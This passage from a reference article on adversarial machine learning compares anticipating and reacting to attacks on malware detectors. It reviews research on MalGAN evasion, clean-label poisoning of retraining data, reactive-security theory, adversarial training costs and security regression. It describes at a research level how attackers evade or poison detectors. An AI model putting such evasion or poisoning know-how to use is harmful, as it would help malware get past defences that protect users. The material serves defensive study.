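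Chen and colleagues simulated the analysts with verdicts from VirusTotal, so these results assume that analysts are always right and never late. For the newer collection, they counted an app as malware only if more than 15 antivirus products flagged it, and as benign only if none did, which leaves out the doubtful cases. Herzog and colleagues also simulated an analyst with 400 labels a month, but they counted an app as malware if just two products flagged it, so their test includes more of the malware on which products disagree.

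### Letting the detector label its own data

Defenders can reduce manual labelling by treating the detector's confident verdicts as labels, known as pseudo-labels. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) combines these with labels from analysts. In each update, analysts first label a few informative files. The defender retrains the detector on those files, uses it to label the remaining files it can classify confidently, and then trains it again on all the labelled files. On Android and Windows data, this method reduced manual labelling by up to 90% and performed about as well as retraining on fully labelled data.

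Analysts' labels take priority over pseudo-labels because a mistaken pseudo-label can cause more mistakes. In Barbero and colleagues' test, DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updated itself using only its own predictions, performed steadily for most of two years, then got sharply worse in the last four months as it learned from its own errors. *ADAPT* (2025), which proposes a better way to assign pseudo-labels, also accepts that a detector may eventually need real labels.

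He and colleagues found that drift detectors identify a high proportion of adversarial malware, probably because the alterations make files look unusual. However, an attacker can keep altering a program until it is far on the benign side of the boundary. Transcendent with the distance score would then treat it as a typical benign file, and a method that selects uncertain files would not select it. Pseudo-labelling could even add it to the training data as harmless. The pseudo loss uses the labels of neighbouring apps, so it will also be low if the altered program lies among benign ones. To catch such a file, the vendor needs evidence from outside the model, such as a customer's report, another product's verdict or the results of running the file in a controlled environment.

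### Ten rounds of retraining

A vendor that finds and labels evasive files may still be protected only briefly. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) tested this by letting an attacker and a defender take turns. The attack, MalGAN, uses two neural networks. A generator chooses features to add to a malicious program's vector, and a surrogate for the target detector provides the gradient used to train the generator.

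The data came from about 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malicious. A vector of 160 ones and zeros recorded which system functions each program calls. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, detected about 95% of the malware in the test set before MalGAN altered the vectors and 0.2% afterwards.

Hu and Tan then retrained the random forest on the altered examples, and it detected all of them. Next they retrained MalGAN against the updated detector, which detected none of the newly altered malware. They repeated the exchange ten times with the same result. The attacker needed only one pass through the training data each time, compared with about 40 for the first attack.

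This is good evidence that a detector can learn to recognise one batch of adversarial examples without learning to resist the method that produced them. It also shows how automation favours the attacker, who can start on the next batch as soon as the update is out, while the defender has to collect and label samples first. Hu and Tan argue that this delay leaves malware enough time to spread, but they didn't measure how long either side would take outside the experiment, which determines whether a reactive defender can keep up.

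The experiment has other limits:

- MalGAN altered only vectors, so Hu and Tan never built a changed program or checked that one still worked.
- The attacker knew which features the detector used. A detector with thousands of features of several kinds would be harder to imitate.
- Each pass through the data involves well over ten thousand altered vectors, and the attacker needs the detector's verdict on them. That is easy with a private copy of the detector. On a vendor's server, a system that monitors query histories, such as the one Rashid and Such (2023) propose in *MalProtect*, might notice the attempt.
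- Hu and Tan don't report false positives after retraining, so it isn't clear that a vendor could have released the updated detectors.

The result also depends on the defence. MalGAN can only add features, so it could not have made a monotonic detector miss any malware the detector already caught. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, a defender that combined the models from every round still caught most malicious websites after nine attacker rounds, provided it had guessed the attacker's algorithm correctly. The ten rounds are therefore stronger evidence against simple retraining on past examples than against reactive defence in general.

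### Poisoning the update

Regular retraining also exposes the detector to poisoning, because an attacker can submit files that will make the next model worse. Biggio and Roli describe the strongest form of poisoning as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train the model on data that include the poisoned samples, and the outer problem is to adjust those samples to maximise the trained model's error. The attacker may want errors of any kind, so that the detector becomes useless, or one particular error, such as classifying a certain piece of malware as benign.

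Poisoning is older than most research on adversarial malware. Biggio and Roli date the earliest poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010. One misled a system that generated malware signatures automatically. Another used spam full of ordinary words to train a filter to treat those words as signs of spam, so that it began to block legitimate email. Biggio and Roli also mention an accusation, which Kaspersky denied, that the company had planted harmless files on VirusTotal to make competitors' products raise false alarms.

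Checking labels does not prevent attackers from poisoning the data used for retraining, because in a clean-label attack every poisoned sample has the correct label. For example, an attacker could publish many harmless apps that combine a suspicious permission with an unusual component. Analysts correctly label them benign, and the retrained detector learns to associate the component with harmless apps. The attacker then adds the component to malware that needs the permission, so that the detector will classify it as benign.

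Active learning may make poisoning easier. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker could design apps with a high pseudo loss so that the system sends them to an analyst. If 20 of the month's 50 labels went to such apps, the attacker would have supplied 40% of the new training data and left analysts less time for real threats. Chen and colleagues also update their model from its previous state instead of retraining from scratch, because this gives the newest samples more influence. This helps the model follow drift but probably also makes poisoned samples more effective.

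A vendor can respond by limiting how many training samples come from one source and by keeping a trusted set of older files. Before releasing an update, it can train the model with and without a suspicious group of samples and compare the results on the trusted set. This comparison should expose an attack that causes widespread errors. It may miss a clean-label attack aimed at one component, because few trusted files will contain that component, so the overall scores will hardly change. Biggio and Roli note that researchers have also used combinations of classifiers against poisoning, but Chen and colleagues consider protecting active learning an open problem.

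## When is it better to anticipate, and when to react?

Most security guidance favours anticipation. If a defender waits for attacks, each new trick works for a while. In a 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues also expect a classifier designed against simulated attacks to stay useful for longer, need less human intervention and have less severe weaknesses, though the chapter does not measure this. The obvious drawback of anticipation is that the defender may devote substantial resources to attacks that never come.

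Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, challenged the usual view with a mathematical model of a company's head of information security, who doesn't have enough money to fix every weakness. They proved that a defender who only responds to past attacks can do almost as well as one who plans ahead with full knowledge, under certain conditions that malware meets only in part.

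### The attack graph and the budget

The model represents a company's systems as a graph. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path that begins at a fixed starting state. Each state has a reward for the attacker, and an attack's payoff is the sum of the rewards along its path.

The defender divides a fixed budget B among the edges. If d(e) is the amount spent on edge e, an attack a costs the attacker

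cost(a, d) = sum of d(e) ÷ w(e) over the edges e in a

Here w(e) is the edge's attack surface, which measures how hard the edge is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to bricking up a hallway, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. Spending makes an edge more expensive to use but never closes it completely. The defender hopes attackers will go elsewhere once their profit (payoff minus cost) or their return (payoff divided by cost) is low enough.

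The proactive defender in this model knows the whole graph and every reward, but has to choose one allocation and keep it. The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the graph. Each round goes as follows:

1. The defender allocates the budget.
2. The attacker, who can see the allocation, chooses a path.
3. The defender learns which edges the attacker used and how large their attack surfaces are.
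4. The attacker pays the cost and collects the payoff.

### How the reactive defender learns

The reactive defender moves money gradually towards the edges that attackers use. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is

share of budget for edge e = (1/β)^(n(e)/w(e)) ÷ the sum of the same term over all edges seen so far

where n(e) is the number of past attacks that used the edge. The number β, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the defender reacts. A tiny β would send almost the whole budget to an edge in the latest attack, and a β close to 1 would leave the budget nearly where it was. After t attacks that have revealed m edges, Barth and colleagues set

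β = 1 ÷ (1 + √(2 log m ÷ (t + 1)))

Suppose that of ten attacks, seven used one edge and three used a second, equally exposed edge. Then β is 0.74, and the defender spends 77% of the budget on the first edge and 23% on the second. A defender who spent the whole budget on the most recently attacked edge would leave the other undefended. As attacks accumulate, β moves closer to 1, so a single new attack shifts less of the budget.

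### The bound and its meaning

Barth and colleagues prove that after T attacks on a graph with m edges, the attacker's average profit against this defender exceeds the average profit against the best fixed allocation by at most

B √(log m ÷ 2T) + B (log m + v) ÷ T

where v is the average of 1/w(e). In other words, the reactive defender's disadvantage per attack shrinks towards zero as attacks continue, whatever the attacker does. With 100 edges that all have an attack surface of 1, the disadvantage is at most 21% of the budget per attack after 100 attacks, and 1.6% after 10,000. A similar result holds for the attacker's return.

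No reactive rule could shrink the gap much faster in every case. If an attacker tosses a coin each round to choose between two edges, past attacks don't help predict the next one, so a reactive defender can do no better than guess. But by chance, one edge will have been attacked more often, and the best fixed allocation, chosen with hindsight, puts the whole budget there.

The bound compares both defenders on the same list of attacks, so the payoffs cancel and only the costs that each defender imposed on the attacker are left. The comparison therefore omits the benefit of any attacks that a proactive defence would have deterred altogether.

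Reacting can also be better than anticipating, because a proactive defender may be wrong about what attackers want. Suppose 20 targets look alike but only one has any value. If a proactive defender doesn't know which one it is, they have to spread the budget evenly, and the attacker's return is 20 times what it would be if the defender had known. A reactive defender finds the valuable target by watching where the attacks go.

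In another of the paper's examples, a defender has a budget of 9 and two targets to protect, worth 1 and 10 to the attacker. A defender who expects attackers to maximise profit spends all 9 on the second target, so attacking either target yields a profit of 1. An attacker who maximises return on investment then takes the first target at no cost, for an infinite return. The same reactive rule works for both kinds of attacker.

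### Do the conditions hold for malware?

The proof requires that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can reallocate the budget without penalty, and that the defender sees each attack afterwards.

Barth and colleagues accept that reaction works poorly against catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no later chance to use what the attack revealed. Their example of a survivable loss is the theft of credit card numbers. A hospital may not survive ransomware that destroys its records, but for the antivirus vendor that missed it, the same attack affects one customer among millions and provides a useful sample for protecting the rest. Whether an attack is survivable depends on whose losses count, so a vendor and its customers may reasonably disagree about how much to rely on reaction.

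The requirement to see each attack is harder to meet. In the model, the defender learns the attacker's path after every round, whether or not the attack did much damage. A vendor may learn about a successful evasion late or never. The attacks in its training set are therefore mostly the ones people noticed, and it could strengthen the wrong edges without realising it.

A malware detection vendor can shift only part of its budget from one defence to another. It can reassign analysts within a day, much as Barth and colleagues imagine moving staff from firewall rules to database controls, but it can't recover the computing time it spent hardening a model against the wrong attack. Barth and colleagues also assume that the defender can respond before the next attack, whereas a malware author can send out thousands of copies of an evasive program while the vendor is still testing an update.

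The reactive rule also gives no protection against new attacks, because it allocates no budget to an edge until somebody has used it. An attacker who never took the same route twice would never meet any defence. In the model this hardly affects the comparison, since a fixed defender has to spread the budget thinly over all those routes and does little better. In malware detection, however, one design decision can block a whole class of routes. A monotonic detector, whose score never falls when an attacker adds content, stops every padded variant of a program it already detects. The model can represent this only as an edge that all those routes share, and a vendor that responds to each variant with a narrow signature leaves that edge undefended.

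The theorem is therefore weak evidence that malware vendors can safely wait for attacks, but better evidence that defenders who react should learn from the whole record instead of the latest incident. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a detector did better when it kept the models from every round. Barth and colleagues also advise discounting older attacks exponentially, although their rule counts old and new attacks on an edge equally.

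### Time to evade and time to repair

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, describe the choice using two quantities. δP is the time and effort an attacker needs to degrade the model, and δR is the time the defender needs to detect and repair the damage. Proactive research aims to raise δP, while reactive research aims to lower δR. Sethi and colleagues argue that δP and δR are connected, because a design that makes evasion harder can also make recovery harder.

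One example uses samples described by N features, each either 0 or 1. The legitimate training sample has all ones, and the malicious sample has all zeros. A restrictive classifier accepts a sample as legitimate only if every feature is 1, while a simple classifier checks just one feature. With ten features, a random probe has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting past the restrictive classifier and a 1 in 2 chance of getting past the simple one. But any probe that gets past the restrictive classifier is identical to the legitimate sample, so retraining on the same features cannot separate them. A probe that gets past the simple classifier has only a 1 in 512 chance of being identical to the legitimate sample. Otherwise, it contains at least one zero that an updated model can use to detect it.

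Security researchers call the first outcome data nullification. To recover from it, the defender has to find new features and collect new data, which takes much longer than retraining.

In the experiments, the attacker could only submit samples and see whether the classifier accepted them. The attack first probed for accepted samples, then combined those to make more. Sethi and colleagues used two measures of how hard recovery would be:

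- *Data leakage* is the share of attack samples that a separate model mistakes for the legitimate training data.
- *Adversarial margin density* comes from 50 linear models, each trained on a random half of the features. It is the share of successful attack samples on which the models' votes split more evenly than about 75 to 25. A high value is good for the defender, because it means that the attacker has imitated only some of the features.

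| Data | Classifier | Attack samples accepted | Data leakage | Adversarial margin density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 features | Restrictive | 56% | 67% | 0 |
| Synthetic, 2 features | Ordinary two-class | 89% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | Restrictive | 4% | 67% | 0 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | Ordinary two-class | 99% | 10% | 0.28 |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | Restrictive | 88% | 23% | 0 |
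| Mouse movements of people and bots | Ordinary two-class | 99% | 1% | 0.14 |

The restrictive classifier admitted fewer attacks every time, but those it admitted were harder to tell from legitimate samples. The value of this trade-off varied widely between datasets. On the synthetic data with ten features, the restrictive classifier stopped 96% of attack samples, which might justify harder recovery. On the mouse-movement data, it stopped only 12% and still made recovery harder.

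Using an ensemble of models did not avoid the problem. When a more careful attacker trained his own ensemble on the probes and kept only the samples it was confident about, the margin density of the defender's ensemble on a set of phishing pages fell from 0.62 to 0.19. Randomising the classifier's answers helped only until the attacker repeated each probe five times.

Sethi and colleagues instead propose withholding some informative features from the deployed classifier. On the phishing pages, removing half of the features lowered training accuracy from 93.1% to 89.4% and left evasion at 99%. But only 47% of the attack samples also evaded a second model trained on the withheld features, so the defender could use that model to recover. They argue that the defence doesn't depend on secrecy, since the attacker knows the features exist and is only misled about their importance. This argument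 is unconvincing because an attacker who learned about the second model could imitate those features too.

A companion paper, *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018), presents Predict-Detect, a system based on this kind of foresight. Sethi and Kantardzic report that it detected simulated attacks and recovered from them with labels for under 6% of the data on average, while conventional drift detectors with few labels missed the attacks. They conclude that a defender should avoid data nullification even if this makes evasion slightly easier.

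The 2018 experiments by Sethi and colleagues used no malware data. Their attacker could succeed with any sample that the classifier accepted, while a malware author starts from a particular program that has to keep working. That requirement should make perfect imitation rarer, and an analyst can run a suspicious program to see what it does even if its features look harmless. The margin density is also a stand-in for recovery time, which they didn't measure in days. The results don't show that hardened malware detectors recover slowly, but they are a good reason to test whether they do.

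### An illustrative calculation

The two quantities allow a simple comparison, here with invented figures. Suppose an attacker needs 20 days to find a way past the detector, the vendor needs 10 days to notice and repair it, and the attacker then starts again. The detector is open to attack for 10 days in every 30:

share of time exposed = δR ÷ (δP + δR)

The vendor could invest in anticipation and triple the first figure, or invest in faster repair and cut the second to a third.

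| | Days to evade | Days to repair | Time exposed | Breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 | 33% | 12 |
| Anticipation | 60 | 10 | 14% | 5 |
| Faster repair | 20 | 3.3 | 14% | 16 |

Both investments leave the detector exposed for about 52 days a year, but faster repair leads to three times as many breaches, each of them shorter. It even leads to more breaches than making neither investment, because the attacker starts working on the next breach sooner.

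If each breach causes a fixed loss F and each day of exposure costs a further c, then

annual loss = 365 ÷ (δP + δR) × (F + c × δR)

The daily part of the loss is the same for both investments. The fixed part is about 5F with anticipation and 16F with faster repair, so anticipation is better whenever a breach carries any fixed loss. Theft of a customer database is a fixed loss because it may take only an hour. In this model, faster repair reduces the annual loss only if F is less than δP × c, which here is the cost of 20 days of exposure. If F is larger than that, faster repair is worse than doing nothing.

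Faster repair is better if a breach does harm at an increasing rate, as it can when an infection spreads from machine to machine. For example, if harm is proportional to the square of a breach's duration, five breaches of 10 days do about three times as much harm as 16 breaches of 3.3 days.

In this calculation, either investment reduces the access an attacker gains per day of work from half a day to a sixth of a day. The two therefore equally deter an attacker who earns money from continued access, for example by renting out infected machines, but only anticipation deters one who earns a fixed sum per breach.

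Real attackers don't strictly take turns. One can prepare the next evasion while the current one still works, and several can work at once. Hu and Tan's MalGAN also needed far less training to beat a retrained detector than to beat the original. Tripling one figure may cost much more than cutting the other to a third, so a vendor needs to know what each improvement costs before using the comparison to choose between them.

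### What each approach costs

| Cost | Anticipating attacks | Reacting to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of ordinary malware | Often falls a little after hardening, occasionally a lot | Usually improves, since the training data are more recent |
| False positives | Can rise when the model learns to distrust harmless-looking features | Can rise with any update, so each one needs a test on clean files |
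| Computing | Generating attacks for training is expensive, and some defences slow every scan | Retraining costs less each time but never ends |
| Analyst labour | Mostly before release, in modelling and building attacks | Continuous, in finding and labelling missed malware |
| A correct threat model | Essential | Less important, though the features still have to capture the attack |
| Seeing the attack | Not needed before release | Essential |

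Adversarial training often weakens ordinary detection, but not always. *RoMA* (2025), which covers models that attribute malware to its source, found that two models without adversarial training were more accurate on unaltered files than all the adversarially trained models except the paper's own. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* found that stronger adversarial training lowered the detection rate of detectors that adapt to drift. By contrast, *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) reports that adversarial training slightly raised a detector's accuracy on clean data. The paper notes that the hardened models had 15 more rounds of training than the original, which may explain some of the gain.

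Overall accuracy can hide a rise in false positives. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), the adversarially trained models were about as accurate as the ordinary one, but they tended to miss less malware and flag more harmless programs. A vendor that cannot accept more false alarms would need to raise the detection threshold, and would lose some of the improvement in malware detection.

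Published figures for computing overhead need careful reading. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) compares several defences using 800,000 Windows files from the EMBER collection. It reports an overhead of 1.76 times for the defence it proposes, 8 to 12 times for adversarial training, and 4 to 22 times for smoothing, which classifies many versions or pieces of a file.

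These figures don't all measure the same thing. The paper first describes the factor of 8 to 12 as extra training time, then lists adversarial training as ten times slower at classifying files. Adversarial training changes a model's weights but not its size, so the hardened model should classify files as fast as the original. Smoothing, however, adds computation to every scan.

The figures are also a limited guide to how a working product would perform, because Chaudhary and Doppalpudi ran the models on H100 graphics processors, which are data-centre hardware, with features extracted beforehand. A real scanner also has to open and parse each file, so the relative slowdown of a whole scan is probably smaller. Their headline speed of 1.26 million files a second excludes the defence's own steps. With those steps included and smaller batches, the speed was 11,638 files a second.

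Their cost estimates are even less reliable. They put the cost of classifying a million files a day at $133 without a defence and $1,334 with adversarial training, and conclude that adversarial training isn't viable in production. But $133 is the price of renting one processor for 24 hours at their quoted rate, and at the speed they report, the undefended model would classify a million files in about 49 seconds.

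The same comparison gives an idea of the defences' other drawbacks. Adversarial training lowered the malware detection rate from 93.0% to 91.8%, and smoothing lowered it to 90.3%. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi define clean accuracy as the share of benign files classified correctly, which implies a false-positive rate of 8.6% without a defence, 9.2% with adversarial training and 10.7% with smoothing. All of these rates are too high for a consumer antivirus product, so the differences may not hold at a threshold that a vendor would use.

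An incorrect threat model can waste most of the effort put into anticipating attacks. *How to Train your Antivirus* tested a detector hardened with gradient-based examples, which alter feature vectors, against an attacker limited to changes that could be made to a real program. The attack still succeeded about 72% of the time. The hardening gave little protection, but an ordinary test would not have revealed this because the detector kept its high accuracy on unaltered files.

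A reactive defender faces a similar risk if evasive files enter the training data under the wrong label. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* measured the effect by adding adversarial malware labelled as harmless to a classifier's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. This was a deliberate poisoning test in which every added file was mislabelled, so it does not represent a vendor's normal conditions. However, automatic labelling could introduce the same error by accident, and retraining more often would then spread it faster.

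## Can one detector be both hardened in advance and updated after attacks?

A vendor can usually combine the two approaches, and even a detector hardened before release will need updates because of concept drift. However, hardening can make a model worse at recognising new malware, and an update can undo the hardening. Recent studies of the combination update their detectors with ordinary recent malware or with altered malware that the researchers generated, not with evasive files captured in use. They therefore show how hardening and updating interact, but not how well a vendor would recover from a real attack.

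### A detector that realigns itself every month

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* starts from AdvDA, a detector of Windows malware designed to cope with concept drift when few recent files have labels. AdvDA converts each program into an image and passes it through neural networks. A generator reduces the image to 512 features, and a classifier uses them to label the program as malicious or benign. A third network, the discriminator, tries to tell from the same features whether the file is old or recent. The generator and classifier learn by minimising

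loss on old files + λ₁ × loss on recent files + λ₂ × divergence

where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights, and the divergence is high when the discriminator can easily tell old files from recent ones. The generator therefore learns features that look similar in both groups, so that what the classifier learned from many old labels still applies to new malware.

The old malware dates from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, the researchers retrained AdvDA on the old files and 500 labelled files from that month, then tested it on the next month's malware. In each of the five test months, between 35% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. The benign files had no dates, so the tests could not reflect changes in benign software over time, and the false-positive rate might rise more in real use.

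### Five ways to harden it

After each monthly adaptation, the researchers trained the model further on files altered by two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD uses full knowledge of the model and slightly changes every pixel of the image, with a limit of either 2 or 8 of the 255 brightness steps. MalGuise alters the program itself and uses only the detector's score. It redirects a function call to new code at the end of the file. This code makes the original call, runs instructions that have no effect, and jumps back. A tree search chooses which calls to redirect, with 40 trials at each of up to six stages.

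All five variants of the defence alter the recent training files. They differ in the attack they use and in how they treat the old files:

- DART (clean) applies PGD to recent files and leaves old ones unchanged.
- DART (adv) also applies PGD to old files, so as to make the classifier as wrong as possible.
- DART (kl) also applies PGD to old files, but moves the classifier's output as far as possible from its output on the original.
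- MalGuise (clean) runs MalGuise on recent malware only.
- MalGuise (adv) runs MalGuise on old malware too.

The first three adapt DART, an earlier defence for image classifiers. The researchers trained every method at both PGD strengths, which gave nine models to compare, including the undefended one.

### Testing every model on the same malware

Attack success rates can mislead when models detect different malware before the attack. Suppose model A detects 900 of 1,000 malicious programs and model B detects 300. An attack then hides 90 of the programs A detected and 15 of those B detected, for success rates of 10% and 5%. B looks more robust, but A's 900 include many programs that it only just detected, and these are the easiest to hide. B had already missed most of them, so the attack's success rate against B excludes them.

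The researchers avoided this problem by attacking only a common malware set, the programs that all nine models detect when each model's threshold is set to give the same false-positive rate. The attack success rate therefore has the same denominator for every model.

This makes the ranking fairer but the absolute rates less informative. The weakest model largely determines which programs qualify, so the set contains mainly malware that is easy to detect. Attacks would probably succeed more often if each model were tested on all the malware it detects. Adding a tenth model could shrink the set and change the results for the other nine, which makes the rates hard to compare with those from other papers. The set can also be small. It had 541 programs in November at a 2% false-positive rate, but in September, at 0.5%, it had only 54 of the 1,337 malicious programs collected that month.

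### Results against the two attacks

The table gives averages over the five monthly tests. The attack success rates are also averaged over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. "Small" and "large" are the PGD strengths used in training, and the PGD column shows the success rate of the large attack.

| Model | Large PGD attack | MalGuise attack | Detection of unaltered malware | Training hours per update |
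|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDA, undefended | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| DART (clean), small | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| DART (adv), small | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| DART (kl), small | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| DART (clean), large | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| DART (adv), large | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| DART (kl), large | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
| MalGuise (clean) | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
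| MalGuise (adv) | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Against the small PGD attack, the models trained at that strength did much better. The attack succeeded 28.6% of the time against DART (clean), 3.7% against DART (kl) and 3.2% against DART (adv), so altering the old files as well as the recent ones greatly reduced its success. But this protection mostly disappeared when the attacker made larger changes, and training against larger changes lowered the detection of unaltered malware by 10 to 13 percentage points. PGD also produced only altered images, which nobody turned back into working programs, so the results are stronger evidence about the model than about malware that could evade it.

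The MalGuise results are more relevant to a vendor because the attack changes real programs. MalGuise (clean) reduced the attack's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% with almost no loss of ordinary detection, but it required about three times as much training. The attack's success rate in that column is lowest against MalGuise (adv), but that model is a much worse detector. Multiplying each model's ordinary detection rate by the share of attacks that failed gives a rough estimate of how much altered malware it would catch: 61% for the undefended model, 66% for MalGuise (clean) and 30% for MalGuise (adv).

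The paper's explanations for these results are less certain than the results. The researchers attribute MalGuise's low success against undefended AdvDA to the image network and the drift-adapted features, which may smooth out small local changes. They confirmed that their copy of the attack worked by testing it on MalConv, which it evaded over 90% of the time. But they did not test the same image network without drift adaptation, so the experiment can't show which part helped, if either did. They also suggest that MalGuise (adv) detects so little because the model learns nothing general from changes to one program. Another possible cause is that the altered old malware replaced the originals in training, whereas other defenders train on both.

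The table also shows that, as described earlier, neither kind of hardening reliably helped against the other attack. The small differences between the DART models in the MalGuise column are well within the variation between months. The researchers propose running one model of each kind and flagging a file if either model flags it, but they have not tested this. If each model had a 1% false-positive rate, the pair's would be between 1% and 2%, so the vendor might have to raise both thresholds and detect less malware.

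When a vendor screens for drift, an attack has to succeed against both the classifier and the drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) makes this point and reports cases where attacks that fool the classifier work poorly on the drift detector.

### A contest played out before release

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) treats the exchange between attacker and defender as a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The outer problem is to choose detector parameters that minimise average loss on attacked programs. The inner problem is to find the edits that best hide each program from a given detector without changing what the program does. This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, except that the attacker can have a separate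 measure of success.

They approximated the solution by alternating between the two sides:

1. Train a random forest on unaltered programs.
2. Attack it with MAB-Malware, which learns by trial and error which edits to a file work, such as adding sections or appending harmless content.
3. Add the successful altered programs to those from all earlier rounds, label them as malicious and retrain the detector.
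4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack produces no new evasive programs.

The researchers built a separate detector for each of three malware families and compared the full process against a single round and against no hardening. They used MAB-Malware to attack each finished detector directly, which is a harder test than replaying old examples. The table gives the evasion rate, with the average number of queries per successful evasion in brackets.

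| Family | No hardening | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% (16) | 6.25% (932) | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% (31) | 45.28% (80) | 1.89% (3,118) |
| DCRat | 96.00% (16) | 90.00% (60) | 0% |

The improvement is large, especially for DCRat, which one round barely helped. (The paper's text describes a slight rise in DCRat's evasion rate after that round, but its table shows a small fall.) However, each family had only 250 malicious programs to split between training, tuning and testing, and the percentages imply about 50 in each test set. Zero evasions in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The 1.89% for Strab corresponds to one program in 53, so the reported average of 3,118 queries comes from a single evasion. The test also has too few benign files to show whether the detectors would meet a vendor's limit on false positives.

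Both versions are proactive in the sense used in this reference, because the defender runs the attacks on their own malware before anybody has used them against the detector. The process looks reactive because in every round the defender sees an attack succeed and retrains on the result, and Jurečková and colleagues call the single round a "one-step reactive" defence.

Jurečková and colleagues conclude that the contest reached a practical equilibrium, in which neither side could gain much by continuing. Their evidence is that one attack tool stopped finding new evasions. But a round with few new evasions is weak evidence that no more exist. For Strab, the number of new evasive programs per round went from 128 to 118, 25, 99 and then 1, so anyone who had stopped at 25 would have missed most of the next 99. For DCRat, the attack produced 155 evasive programs three times in a row before it suddenly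 failed.

In Hu and Tan's ten rounds, by contrast, the attacker won every time. Their attacker could add features to a vector freely, while MAB-Malware has a fixed list of edits to real files, which a defender may be able to cover completely. Jurečková and colleagues also kept the examples from every round. Either difference could explain the defender's success against MAB-Malware, and we can't separate their effects by comparing the two experiments.

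### What an ordinary update does to a hardened detector

The drift-adaptive study hardened its models again after every monthly update, so it doesn't show what happens if the vendor skips that step. McFadden and colleagues tested that case on seven Android detectors over three years. Each month, a detector that received updates learned from 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because its verdicts on them were uncertain. The last row of the table covers a defender who also ran one round of simulated attacks on each month's malware and added the results to the update.

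| Treatment | F1 over time | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened once, never updated | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened once, then ordinary updates | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened once, then hardened again at each update | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Updating alone restored ordinary detection but did almost nothing against the attacks, and hardening alone did the reverse. Ordinary updates to a hardened detector made it partly vulnerable again, while repeating the hardening prevented this and lowered the F1 score only slightly. The 19.4% is an average over the whole period, so it doesn't show how quickly the protection wore off.

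These attack figures are probably too favourable to the defender, because the attackers kept the strategies they learned at the start and did not adapt to the hardened or updated detectors. The same white-box attack succeeded 0.1% of the time here, compared with 9.9% against detectors hardened in the same way in the separate test described earlier. The comparison between treatments is still useful, but an attacker who relearns each month might do considerably better than 0.6%.

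Testing drift and attacks separately would miss this interaction. For example, the Android malware competition at the 2025 SaTML conference, described in *DeepTrust* (2025), covered feature-space attacks, problem-space attacks and drift in three separate tracks.

Structural defences should survive updates more easily. A monotonic detector remains monotonic after retraining if the vendor applies the constraint every time, so added content still can't lower its score. Herzog and colleagues attacked their detectors month by month because any update might change a detector's robustness.

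### Old malware that gets through again

An update can also make the detector miss malware it used to catch, even if it improves the overall detection rate. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 old malicious programs before an update and 85 afterwards. It may have gained five and lost none, or gained 15 and lost ten. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call such losses security regression and measure them with the negative flip rate:

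negative flip rate = files that only the old model classified correctly ÷ all files tested

One study updated detectors every three months on Android apps from 2017 to 2019. When a neural network learned only from the newest data, an average of 3.2% of malicious apps went from detected to missed at each update, compared with 1.2% when it trained on all the data so far. For linear models, the rate was as high as 6.4%. At 3%, a vendor with ten million known malicious programs would start to miss 300,000 of them, though signatures would still catch exact copies.

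Ghiani and colleagues reduced the neural network's rate to about 1.1% by penalising the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with a heavier penalty where the old model had been right. However, the new model also keeps some of the old one's mistakes. On a second collection of apps, the penalty lowered the rate from 2.9% to 1.8%, but the detection rate also fell, from 84.9% to 81.3%.

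These tests used ordinary malware, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness. *MADAR* (2025) describes a "Retrograde Malware Attack", in which the attacker reissues old malware, perhaps slightly modified, after incremental updates have made the detector forget it. The attacker can keep trying old programs until one gets through, without understanding the model.

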